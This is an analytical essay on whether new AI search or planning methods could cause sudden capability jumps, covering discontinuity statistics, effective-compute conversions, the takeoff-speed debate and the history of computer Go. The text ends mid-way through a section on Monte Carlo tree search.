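# Sudden capability jumps from new search or planning methods in AI: whether to expect them and how to recognise them

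## What a sudden jump is and what search and planning are

A sudden jump in AI progress, or discontinuity, is an advance far above the earlier trend on some stated measure. People who study the future of AI have long disagreed about whether a new search or planning method could cause one. Some expect a program that can plan ahead well to far outperform earlier programs almost immediately, while others expect each such method to contribute to the existing upward trend.

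In September 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1. It was the first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that o1 did far better than the earlier GPT-4o on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, though it probably took less than 20% more computation to train. Those scores alone can't show whether the trend broke, because that depends on how fast scores were rising before, which scores one looks at, and what happens next.

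### Thinking ahead with six stones

Six stones lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. What should the first player do?

Search means generating and comparing many candidate moves, answers or lines of reasoning before choosing one. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of six, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program moving first can compare its three options. If it takes three stones, the opponent takes the other three and wins. If it takes one, the opponent also takes one, leaving four, and can take all the stones left after the program's next move. If it takes two, the opponent faces four stones and loses in the same way, so the program chooses two.

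This search is also planning, because it runs over sequences of future actions and uses a model (here, just subtraction) of what each action leads to. A language model that drafts fifty answers to a chemistry question and keeps the best one is searching without planning.

A search method needs a way to pick the best candidate. In the stones game, the rules determine the winner, so a program can follow a line of play to the end and see who took the last stone. A program or model that checks whether a candidate answer is right is called a verifier. Mathematics problems with known answers have verifiers that are reliable and take little compute to run. Short stories lack such verifiers, and generating a thousand drafts is not much use without a way to identify the good one.

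Search uses computation every time it runs. From six stones the game can run in 24 different ways, and from twenty stones in 121,415, so a program that checks every line of play needs far more computation for the larger pile. The computation a trained model uses while working on one problem is called test-time compute. Another program might play a million practice games beforehand, which uses training compute, and learn the winning rule (always leave a multiple of four). It can then move instantly from any pile. Each kind of computation can partly replace the other, and game programs often combine them. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, spends most of its computation on the branches that have done best in samples.

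Playing a program against a copy of itself with the lookahead switched off measures how much the lookahead helps. Removing one part of a system to measure its contribution is called an ablation. The result can be converted to a difference in Elo ratings, which predict how players will score against each other. A player rated d Elo points higher should take a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points, which is about 76% for a lead of 200 and about 91% for a lead of 400. If the searching program takes 91% of the game points, then search adds about 400 Elo points to that program in that game.

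### Sizing a jump in years

Elo points, exam scores and bridge lengths can't be compared directly. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of technology for hints about AI, therefore converts every advance into the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress.

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers take the past records on a measure and, for each new record, calculate the average earlier rate of progress, usually assuming a straight line or an exponential curve. They then work out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represents and subtract the years that actually passed. In the worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five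 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

The size of a jump is easy to calculate, but it can depend on the measure chosen. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. They weren't clearly an improvement in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost is weak.

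In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The previous record was 7.8%. The benchmark's makers credited stronger reasoning, which they said allowed more autonomous exploration and planning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported results from Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, on which Opus 5 tied with two existing models and improved far less over its predecessor. The same article puts Anthropic's Fable models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, which would make the jump there about half as large. ARC-AGI-3 was only four months old, so there was hardly any earlier trend to compare the score with. Scores on tests like this can also depend on the harness, which is the software around the model, including its tools, memory, retries and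 prompts. The official scores here exclude outside harnesses, so a record set with one wouldn't be comparable.

The size of a jump depends on the trend line as much as on the measure. Measured by tonnage, Royal Navy ships of the line grew in eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years if one expects linear or exponential growth. If one fits a hyperbola (a curve that steepens toward a vertical line) to the same records, all eleven jumps disappear. The jump for the *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian steamship, shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. A researcher who picks the curve after seeing the data can therefore make a jump appear or vanish. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by using lines and exponentials unless the data very clearly follow something else.

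### A step up or a steeper climb

Suppose a score has been rising along the line y = a + bt, where t is time in years. A level shift raises a, so the score steps up once, and progress may then continue at the old rate b. A slope change alters b, with or without a step.

A sudden jump and a faster rate of improvement often arrive together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts. AI Impacts estimates that the increase equalled 140 years of earlier progress. The rate of improvement also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Land speed records improved faster without such a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history, so someone looking only for jumps would have missed the biggest change in the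 data.

The first high score can't distinguish a one-time jump from the start of faster growth, because a single point fits both. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to keep the old growth rate as the best guess after one discontinuity and switch to a faster rate only after a second. There are now enough AI models to estimate both effects together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, allowing both the height and the slope to differ. Progress sped up on three of the study's four measures, but the fourth, built from a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML, showed no break.

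Fast growth can also look like a jump. Something that multiplies by 15 every year multiplies by 225 in two, so anyone who checks only every second year will mistake a smooth curve for a leap. Surprise is even weaker evidence of a jump, because people are surprised when they weren't watching the trend or when the records were too sparse to support a forecast. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, which the researcher judges. Its method also counts zero discontinuity when a technology stalls for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, even though anyone alive at the time would have been astonished.

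### Converting a new method into years

Effective compute is a convenient single measure of AI progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. A new method's compute-equivalent gain, k, is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match it.

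Now suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor G every year. After t years of ordinary progress it has grown by G^t, and it reaches a multiple of k when G^t = k. Taking logarithms gives the size of the jump:

years gained = ln k / ln G

This works as long as capability depends only on effective compute, because any two systems with the same effective compute will then be equally capable. Capability doesn't have to rise in a straight line.

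A reasonable starting value for G is 15. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. An influential estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 15, and ln 15 is about 2.71.

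A method with k = 10 is then worth 2.30/2.71, or about 0.85, years of progress. Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 times for o1 over GPT-4o on science questions, and around 10 for early reasoning models generally, though anything from 1 to 100 was plausible. By this formula, o1 delivered about ten months of progress at once. The formula ignores the extra test-time compute o1 used on every question.

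Most inventions are smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. At G = 15, a multiplier of 1.2 gains 25 days and a multiplier of 2 gains three months. A method with k = 100,000, far larger than any multiplier Amodei mentions, would gain about 4.3 years. Gaining ten years would require k = 15^10, or about 6 × 10^11.

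The compute part of the 15 is fairly firm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5 times a year. Estimates of the software part vary widely. The same report cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at 6, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models anchors the calculation. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, guesses 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60.

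| Source of the software estimate | Software gain per year | G, with compute at 5× | Worth of k = 10 | Worth of k = 100,000 | k needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 8 | 1.1 years | 5.5 years | 1 × 10^9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 15 | 0.85 years | 4.3 years | 6 × 10^11 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 30 | 0.68 years | 3.4 years | 6 × 10^14 |
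| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 50 | 0.59 years | 2.9 years | 1 × 10^17 |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60× | 300 | 0.40 years | 2.0 years | 6 × 10^24 |

Both extremes are probably wrong for this purpose. Gundlach's figure leaves out better data, which may account for most of the gain. MIRI's figure measures how little compute developers need to match a level that somebody has already reached, and they can do that partly by training a small model on a large one's output, which doesn't move the frontier. Reassuringly, the middle columns show that a tenfold method is worth between five and thirteen months, even though G varies almost fortyfold down the table.

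The single number k is more doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the value of an innovation can depend heavily on the scale at which it is tested and the older model it is compared with. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. According to Epoch AI's summary, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A search method's gain could likewise be modest in a small test and large at the frontier, or the reverse. There is also some double counting, because the yearly software gain already averages in past inventions, including large ones. Part of any new method's k is therefore a continuation of the existing trend.

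### What a ten-year threshold misses

In a field that improves by 7% a year, a method that doubles performance produces a jump of about ten years' progress. In AI, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year (G = 15), doubling it equals only about three months of progress. AI Impacts' thresholds therefore suit slower-moving technologies such as bridges and steamships, but a fast-moving field can hardly ever meet them.

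The *Origin* study's total gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer is a little over 20,000-fold when extrapolated to the largest training runs in its data. If one laboratory had made that entire gain overnight, the jump would be about 3.7 years by the formula, well short of the ten-year threshold for "substantial". Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and a ten-year jump would need a method worth tens of millions of times that growth. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the Elo ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, but this rules out only an enormous jump. Smaller jumps could still matter a great deal, since a sudden jump of ten months would remove ten months of preparation time. For AI, it makes more sense to report k and the years together than to use a fixed threshold.

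The rate of progress against which a jump is measured can also change. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A method worth 0.85 years of progress at the earlier rate would be worth about 0.45 years at the new one.

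That finding also shows how hard it is to tell a single step from a faster rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one step up, at the model called Mythos, with an unchanged rate otherwise. Once he includes the unreleased internal models, he thinks that explanation fails and the rate itself has risen. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts a company 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, and a single tenfold method would put it almost as far ahead, at 0.85 years. If the faster rate holds for a second year, its lead doubles to 1.8 years, while the lead from the single method stays at 0.85.

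## Arguments for and against expecting a jump

A good starting point for estimating whether AI will make a sudden jump is how often other technologies have done so. The fullest count comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers gathered about ninety candidates by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ones, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for historical data on something each invention might have improved, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They left out many inventions because they found no usable data.

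In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports results for 37 technological trends (38 in the final statistics). Ten events put some measure more than a century ahead of a well-established trend, and five more put one ten to a hundred years ahead. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were so noisy or sparse that the departure didn't mean much.

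| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
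| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

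Whether an advance looks like a jump also depends heavily on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

According to AI Impacts, 12 of the 38 trends had at least one clear jump of over a century's progress, and these jumps made up 14% of all progress in the average trend. But the average trend had such a jump only about once every thousand years. At that rate, a single measure has roughly a 1% chance of one in any given decade, and twenty unrelated measures have about an 18% chance of at least one between them. AI has many benchmarks, so a jump on some benchmark is much more likely than a jump on a particular one chosen in advance.

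These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study showed that a third of those met AI Impacts' standard, which is only an assumption, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8% instead of 32%. However, AI Impacts covered only part of the history of some trends and probably missed jumps in the rest, which would make its rates too low.

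A hundred-year jump is a poor standard for a field that moves as fast as AI. The share of total progress that came from jumps, 14%, is more useful because it doesn't depend on how fast a field moves. It suggests that most progress comes in ordinary steps, even in technologies where people suspected jumps.

### What the ten events had in common

Four of the ten events involved a faster way to get something across the Atlantic, and two of them show how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-setting ocean liner in 1909. It couldn't cross an ocean, so its speed didn't count toward the record for crossings. Planes kept getting faster and flying farther. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

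Rockets followed the same course. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous record for a military payload was 288 knots, so the first missile to make the crossing had to break it by a huge margin. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted this. A search method in AI might likewise improve for years on toy problems, then become reliable enough for real work and overtake everything else within months.

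Other jumps happened because someone wanted one feature enough to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. Trends in a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

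Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors both came from surprises in basic physics. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but a ceramic discovered in 1987 worked at over 90. Nuclear weapons development also had a very large budget, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the weapons depend on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material.

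The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

Only two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI, which is too few to settle much. Neither contained a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old. The wider pattern suggests that single benchmarks, which resemble product features, should jump more often than general ability, which many companies are working on directly. Grace leaves open whether such direct effort makes progress smoother.

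### When the last part arrives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects progress to become very fast but without a sudden jump. The two debated this at length online in 2021.

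Some inventions may do nothing useful until every part is in place. Researchers can work on one for years without improving any score, and whoever adds the last part gets the whole benefit at once. If a new planning method is like this, capability will jump. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an extreme version where a single insight turns AI from a pattern matcher into something truly intelligent, with no stage in between.

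Search is a bit like this because it depends on a verifier, but even a mediocre verifier helps. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 50% of the wrong drafts, 31% of the accepted drafts are right. That share rises to 69% if it accepts 10% of the wrong drafts, and to 96% if it accepts 1%. Each improvement to the verifier therefore helps, and no single part produces the whole gain.

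Christiano objects that most inventions are like the verifier. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his reasoning: anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly worse but still quite impressive version last year. When many people are looking for valuable methods, somebody will find the weaker version and use it. Christiano applies the same idea to the whole economy. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double within four years before it doubles within one.

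AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic reason why thresholds might not produce jumps in value. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the intellectual work people do.) Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets reach 500 metres a second, and current guns fire at 100. Gunmakers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money hardly jumps even though bullet speed does. Nuclear weapons, whose cost-effectiveness is doubtful, fit this pattern. But the argument assumes that gunmakers know about the threshold in advance, since otherwise they couldn't invest in reaching it.

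Christiano also guesses that, measured on a logarithmic scale, about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and about 90% from fairly smooth improvement. He was thinking of fields such as combinatorial optimisation and graph algorithms, where researchers usually find a decent method quickly and then improve it slowly. He admits that he doesn't know those fields deeply.

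Some sorting methods are far more efficient than others, but nobody experienced a sudden jump from the worse to the better, because efficient methods were known before people had computers to run the inefficient ones on. Insertion sort puts each new item in its place by comparing it with the items already sorted, which takes about n²/4 comparisons for a list of n items in random order. Merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones and takes about n log₂ n. It needs about 25 times fewer comparisons for a thousand items, and about 12,500 times fewer for a million. The US census used an efficient sorting method in 1890, on punched-card machinery with human help. A machine for merging sorted cards existed by 1938, and John von Neumann wrote down merge sort for computers in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse wrote down insertion sort.

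Reasoning models offer a rough check on Christiano's guess that 10% of progress comes from big steps. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models brought a tenfold gain. If better software makes AI three times as efficient every year, a gain of that size is about 21% of a decade's software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, it's exactly 10%. So this one invention may have contributed as much as Christiano would expect from all the big steps in one or two decades. His guess may be somewhat low for AI, but it would take several such inventions in a decade to show that he is wrong about the general pattern.

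Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. He points to exceptions that somebody could have invented years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. But hardly anyone was trying to improve suitcases, while a great many people are trying to improve AI. The disagreement is about how many of them are looking in the right place, since a thousand researchers improving language models may do little to find a method that works on different principles.

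Another kind of threshold arises when machines replace people entirely. A self-driving car has to be safe in every situation before it can drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common, even if each of their skills had improved gradually. AI Impacts answers that people usually adopt machines piece by piece. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. But some skills can't be adopted separately. For example, a human driver can't use the instant reactions of a computer that steers badly.

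### Compute waiting for a method

Existing hardware could also make a jump possible. Companies own far more chips than they use on any one question, and a search method can use the extra chips to produce better answers. When somebody finds a search method that works on a new kind of problem, the compute available may already be a thousand times what anyone was using on it.

A new search method can cause a level shift, a one-time jump after which progress may be quite slow. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points each time its test-time compute doubles, and a new method lets it use a thousand times more compute. That is about ten doublings, so the program gains about 500 points on the first day. Further gains then depend on more hardware. If the compute available per move doubles every two years, the rating rises by 25 points a year, and gaining another 500 points takes 20 years.

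AI Impacts responds to a closely related argument that AI might improve suddenly with more hardware, because humans outdid other apes with somewhat larger brains. It replies that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using as much as they can afford. A jump would require the opportunity to use extra hardware to appear suddenly, and AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that. A new search method could create such an opportunity, so the reply is a stronger argument against jumps from bigger models than against jumps from search.

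Christiano's objection still applies, because cruder search methods may already have used up much of the spare compute. The supply of chips is another limit. With a fixed number of chips, using a thousand times as much compute on each answer means giving a thousandth as many answers, so the best recorded performance can jump long before the performance available to most users does.

### Training on the results of search

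A search usually finds better moves or answers than the program's first guess. Developers can train the program to produce those better results without searching, which improves its first guess. The next search then starts from a better guess and finds something better still. People who expect a jump conclude that such a program could far surpass the people it learned from, with little outside help.

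How much the program improves depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. If the first round adds g points and every later round adds r times as much as the previous one, the total approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With a first gain of 100 points, the program ends up 200 points higher if r is 0.5 and 1,000 points higher if r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total passes 5,700 points after twenty rounds. A small difference in r can therefore determine whether the total levels off or grows faster and faster, and we can't infer r just from knowing that a loop exists.

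AI Impacts makes a similar point about AI systems that improve AI. Feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, so we need a specific reason to expect that this one will. A fast enough loop would look much like a jump to people living through it, but strictly speaking it wouldn't be one, because each step is only slightly faster than the last.

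Verifiers probably matter most for r. When a flawed model judges a program's essays, training can teach the program to repeat the judge's mistakes. This argument for a jump is therefore much stronger for chess or formal proofs, where results can be checked reliably, than for business strategy.

The larger loop, in which AI systems do AI research, also points to gradual acceleration if early systems help a little and later ones help more. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander describes this pattern in researcher Tom Davidson's work, where early coding assistants speed up research slightly and near-human systems eventually do the vast majority of it. Progress then becomes very fast without any single method causing it.

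### Copying without factories

Copying a program takes minutes, so once somebody has developed one very capable AI system, they could soon run a huge number of copies. Developing a system also tends to take much more compute than running it, so its owner would probably have enough hardware for many copies from the start. It therefore seems that the total amount of machine intelligence in the world could rise almost overnight.

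AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers too, but those computers already have one that is almost as good, so copying the new one improves the world only slightly. Copying would produce a sudden change only if the new program were far better than the old one. In that case the jump would have happened before the program was copied, though copying could make it bigger.

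This objection seems to have no good answer for ordinary software, and the argument is weaker still for search, because the owner of a program that relies on long searches can copy the code for free but not the compute needed to run it.

### A simple core of intelligence

In 2025, Byrnes made the boldest recent case for expecting a jump. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

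Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex works as one general learning method, and the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated design. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. So a learning method exists that can master almost any field by itself, and nobody knows how it works.

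He thinks language models make up for lacking this method with enormous amounts of compute and human effort, so he expects the right method to need very little of either. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Once the new method first looks impressive, he expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach AI that far exceeds people in essentially every field. He expects that work to be finished within two years, and possibly almost immediately.

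Those numbers imply a very large jump. If frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2022, it is now about 625 times as large, so Byrnes's system would use about 1/625,000 as much as a current frontier model. Just matching that model would be a compute-equivalent gain of 625,000, or about 4.9 years of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. But Byrnes expects the new system to do things that language models will never do, however much compute they get. In that case, the jump can't be converted into a finite number of years, because language models would never match the new system by continuing on the old trend.

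Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short partly because a brain-like system would have to work everything out from experience, whereas language models reach a useful level quickly by imitating human writing. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system could do anything that language models can't, and it would be nearly finished by the time people noticed it. He compares this with game programs that learn from scratch, which take a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and much less to go far beyond it.

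This argument has several problems. A method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. The essentials of modern language models could be explained in about thirty pages, but the models took many years to build. The first version of a new method would also probably be inefficient. If it needed a thousand times as much compute as a brain, somebody would run it in a large data centre well before anyone could run it on a gaming card, and the data-centre systems could already do a lot of useful work. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it on human writing even if brains don't learn that way. Either approach would give them something useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period.

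Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, because a model trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling statement instead of asking what it means, as a person would. He also argues that once the new method had started to work, progress would be gradual only if some obstacle took a long time to remove, and he can't think of one. Inefficiency is a plausible candidate, because cutting an algorithm's compute use a thousandfold usually takes many separate improvements.

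Evolution supplies evidence for both sides. It works through small changes that are each useful at the time, so the brain's method probably consists of several parts that help on their own. Researchers who discovered these parts one by one should see gradual improvement. But they might discover the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved, and some parts might then add little until the others are found, which could produce a jump. Similarly, an engineer copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece goes in, even though cruder engines worked long before.

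AI Impacts is also sceptical of the comparison with apes. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do physics, so early humans may have been only modestly better than their relatives at what it was selecting for. Much of what people have achieved may come more from language and sharing inventions than from individual brainpower. As for simplicity, people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps.

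Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, thinks that being good at many things takes many parts and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, so no one discovery should improve everything at once. For example, if a job consists of ten equally long tasks and a new method makes one of them instant, the whole job takes only 10% less time. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, as evidence against this view.

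Byrnes's existence proof shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but his claim about the last 30 person-years also depends on researchers getting most of the benefit in a single step, which the proof doesn't establish. Human children also spend years absorbing what earlier generations worked out, which is some evidence for Hanson's side even if the learning method is simple.

### Would a new paradigm break the trend?

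People who think AI needs an approach beyond language models disagree about what would happen when one arrived. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that such an approach might come soon and would probably continue the existing trend.

Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In the law's usual form, the chance of waiting at least another t years is T/(T + t), so the median wait is T and there is a 25% chance of waiting less than T/3. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so he gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about three years. For something as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding figure is about five years. These estimates are very rough because they use no information about AI except the dates of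 past advances, but they make it hard to be confident that a new approach is decades away.

Alexander thinks the trend would continue because, in the past, new approaches let developers keep turning compute into better results after older ones had stopped doing so efficiently. In his view, if language models hit a limit, companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already knew about. With the best of these, progress would continue from where language models had stopped, at about the same speed.

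But another part of his essay supports expecting a jump. It took five years to get from the invention of the transformer to ChatGPT, and he says most of that time went into scaling up. For a new approach, the data centres would already exist, and a company could give it huge amounts of compute almost immediately. This is the same idle compute that could cause a jump. If five years of scaling up can happen in one, progress in that year won't follow the earlier trend unless the new approach starts out much worse than language models.

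Byrnes rejects the extrapolation because he thinks a different learning method would have its own relationship between compute and performance. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scales is a small precedent for this. Neither view has much direct evidence. Alexander is generalising from a handful of earlier approaches, and Byrnes is generalising from one kind of brain, which nobody has managed to copy.

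AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it had seen justified thinking a large jump more likely in AI than in technologies generally, for which it called the rate "extremely low", though it considered the question open. At that point its historical count was unfinished, and it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The starting probability should therefore be somewhat higher than in AI Impacts' review, but this does little to strengthen the arguments themselves. Of these, idle compute and training on search results seem strongest to me, and both are strongest where a reliable verifier exists.

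### What each side should expect to find

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view should imply different forecasts about the near future from his own, but that it was hard to find any. They eventually settled on a bet about the mathematics olympiad. Their arguments do, however, imply different things about the existing evidence.

If the people who expect jumps are right, the history of game-playing programs should include new search methods that put programs years ahead of the earlier trend, even in games that many strong teams were working on. Christiano's view predicts that a weaker version of each method was already winning games a year or two earlier. His view allows for large jumps mainly in games that few people had worked on, or when somebody suddenly spent much more money than anyone had before.

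Experiments can test whether search works well only once the last missing component is added. If so, removing almost any component should ruin the system's performance, and adding the final one should produce most of the gain. If progress is gradual, each component should help somewhat by itself, and longer training should be able to replace some of the search. Gains should also shrink over repeated rounds of training on search results, unless each round improves the system enough to sustain the gains in the next.

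The trend statistics offer a broader test. A jump from a new method should appear across many benchmarks at about the same time and be too large for growth in training compute to explain. Gradualists expect smaller breaks, concentrated in areas such as mathematics and programming where answers are easy to check. A one-time gain of about ten months would be far too small for Yudkowsky's scenario but large enough to show that a single method can matter.

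None of this tests Byrnes's central claim very well. He expects the jump to come from a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, so a smooth trend in language models is compatible with his view. But he predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one does, the case for a missing core will look much weaker.

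## The record of game-playing programs

Go is the best historical test of these predictions, because programmers worked on it for decades and a new search method was introduced at a known date. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu (beginner) up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Each rank of difference is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts.

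At the end of 1997, Handtalk, the leading Go program of the time, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals, received 11 handicap stones in each game, and won two of the three. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* rates that performance at around 6 kyu. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reports that the strongest programs were still at 6 kyu on KGS, an internet Go server, just before the new search method appeared in 2006. The two ratings come from different systems, so programs may have improved in those nine years, but they can't have improved much.

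Processors became far faster over the same period, which let chess programs look further ahead but did very little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, scores each resulting position with a formula (largely a count of the pieces), and assumes that each side will choose its best move. In Go a player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means checking 1.6 billion sequences instead of 1.9 million. Nobody could write a good scoring formula for Go either, because a player who leads in territory often has a worse position elsewhere as a result. The best formulas judged positions about as well as a beginner, so looking further ahead mostly led a program to positions that a beginner would choose.

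### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with partly random moves and counting the wins, instead of using a formula. One random game provides almost no evidence, but if Black wins 700 out of 1,000, Black is probably ahead. Programmers had experimented with random games in Go since at least 1993. In 2006, programs began using the results to grow a tree of moves, so that later games concentrated on the moves that had done well in earlier ones.

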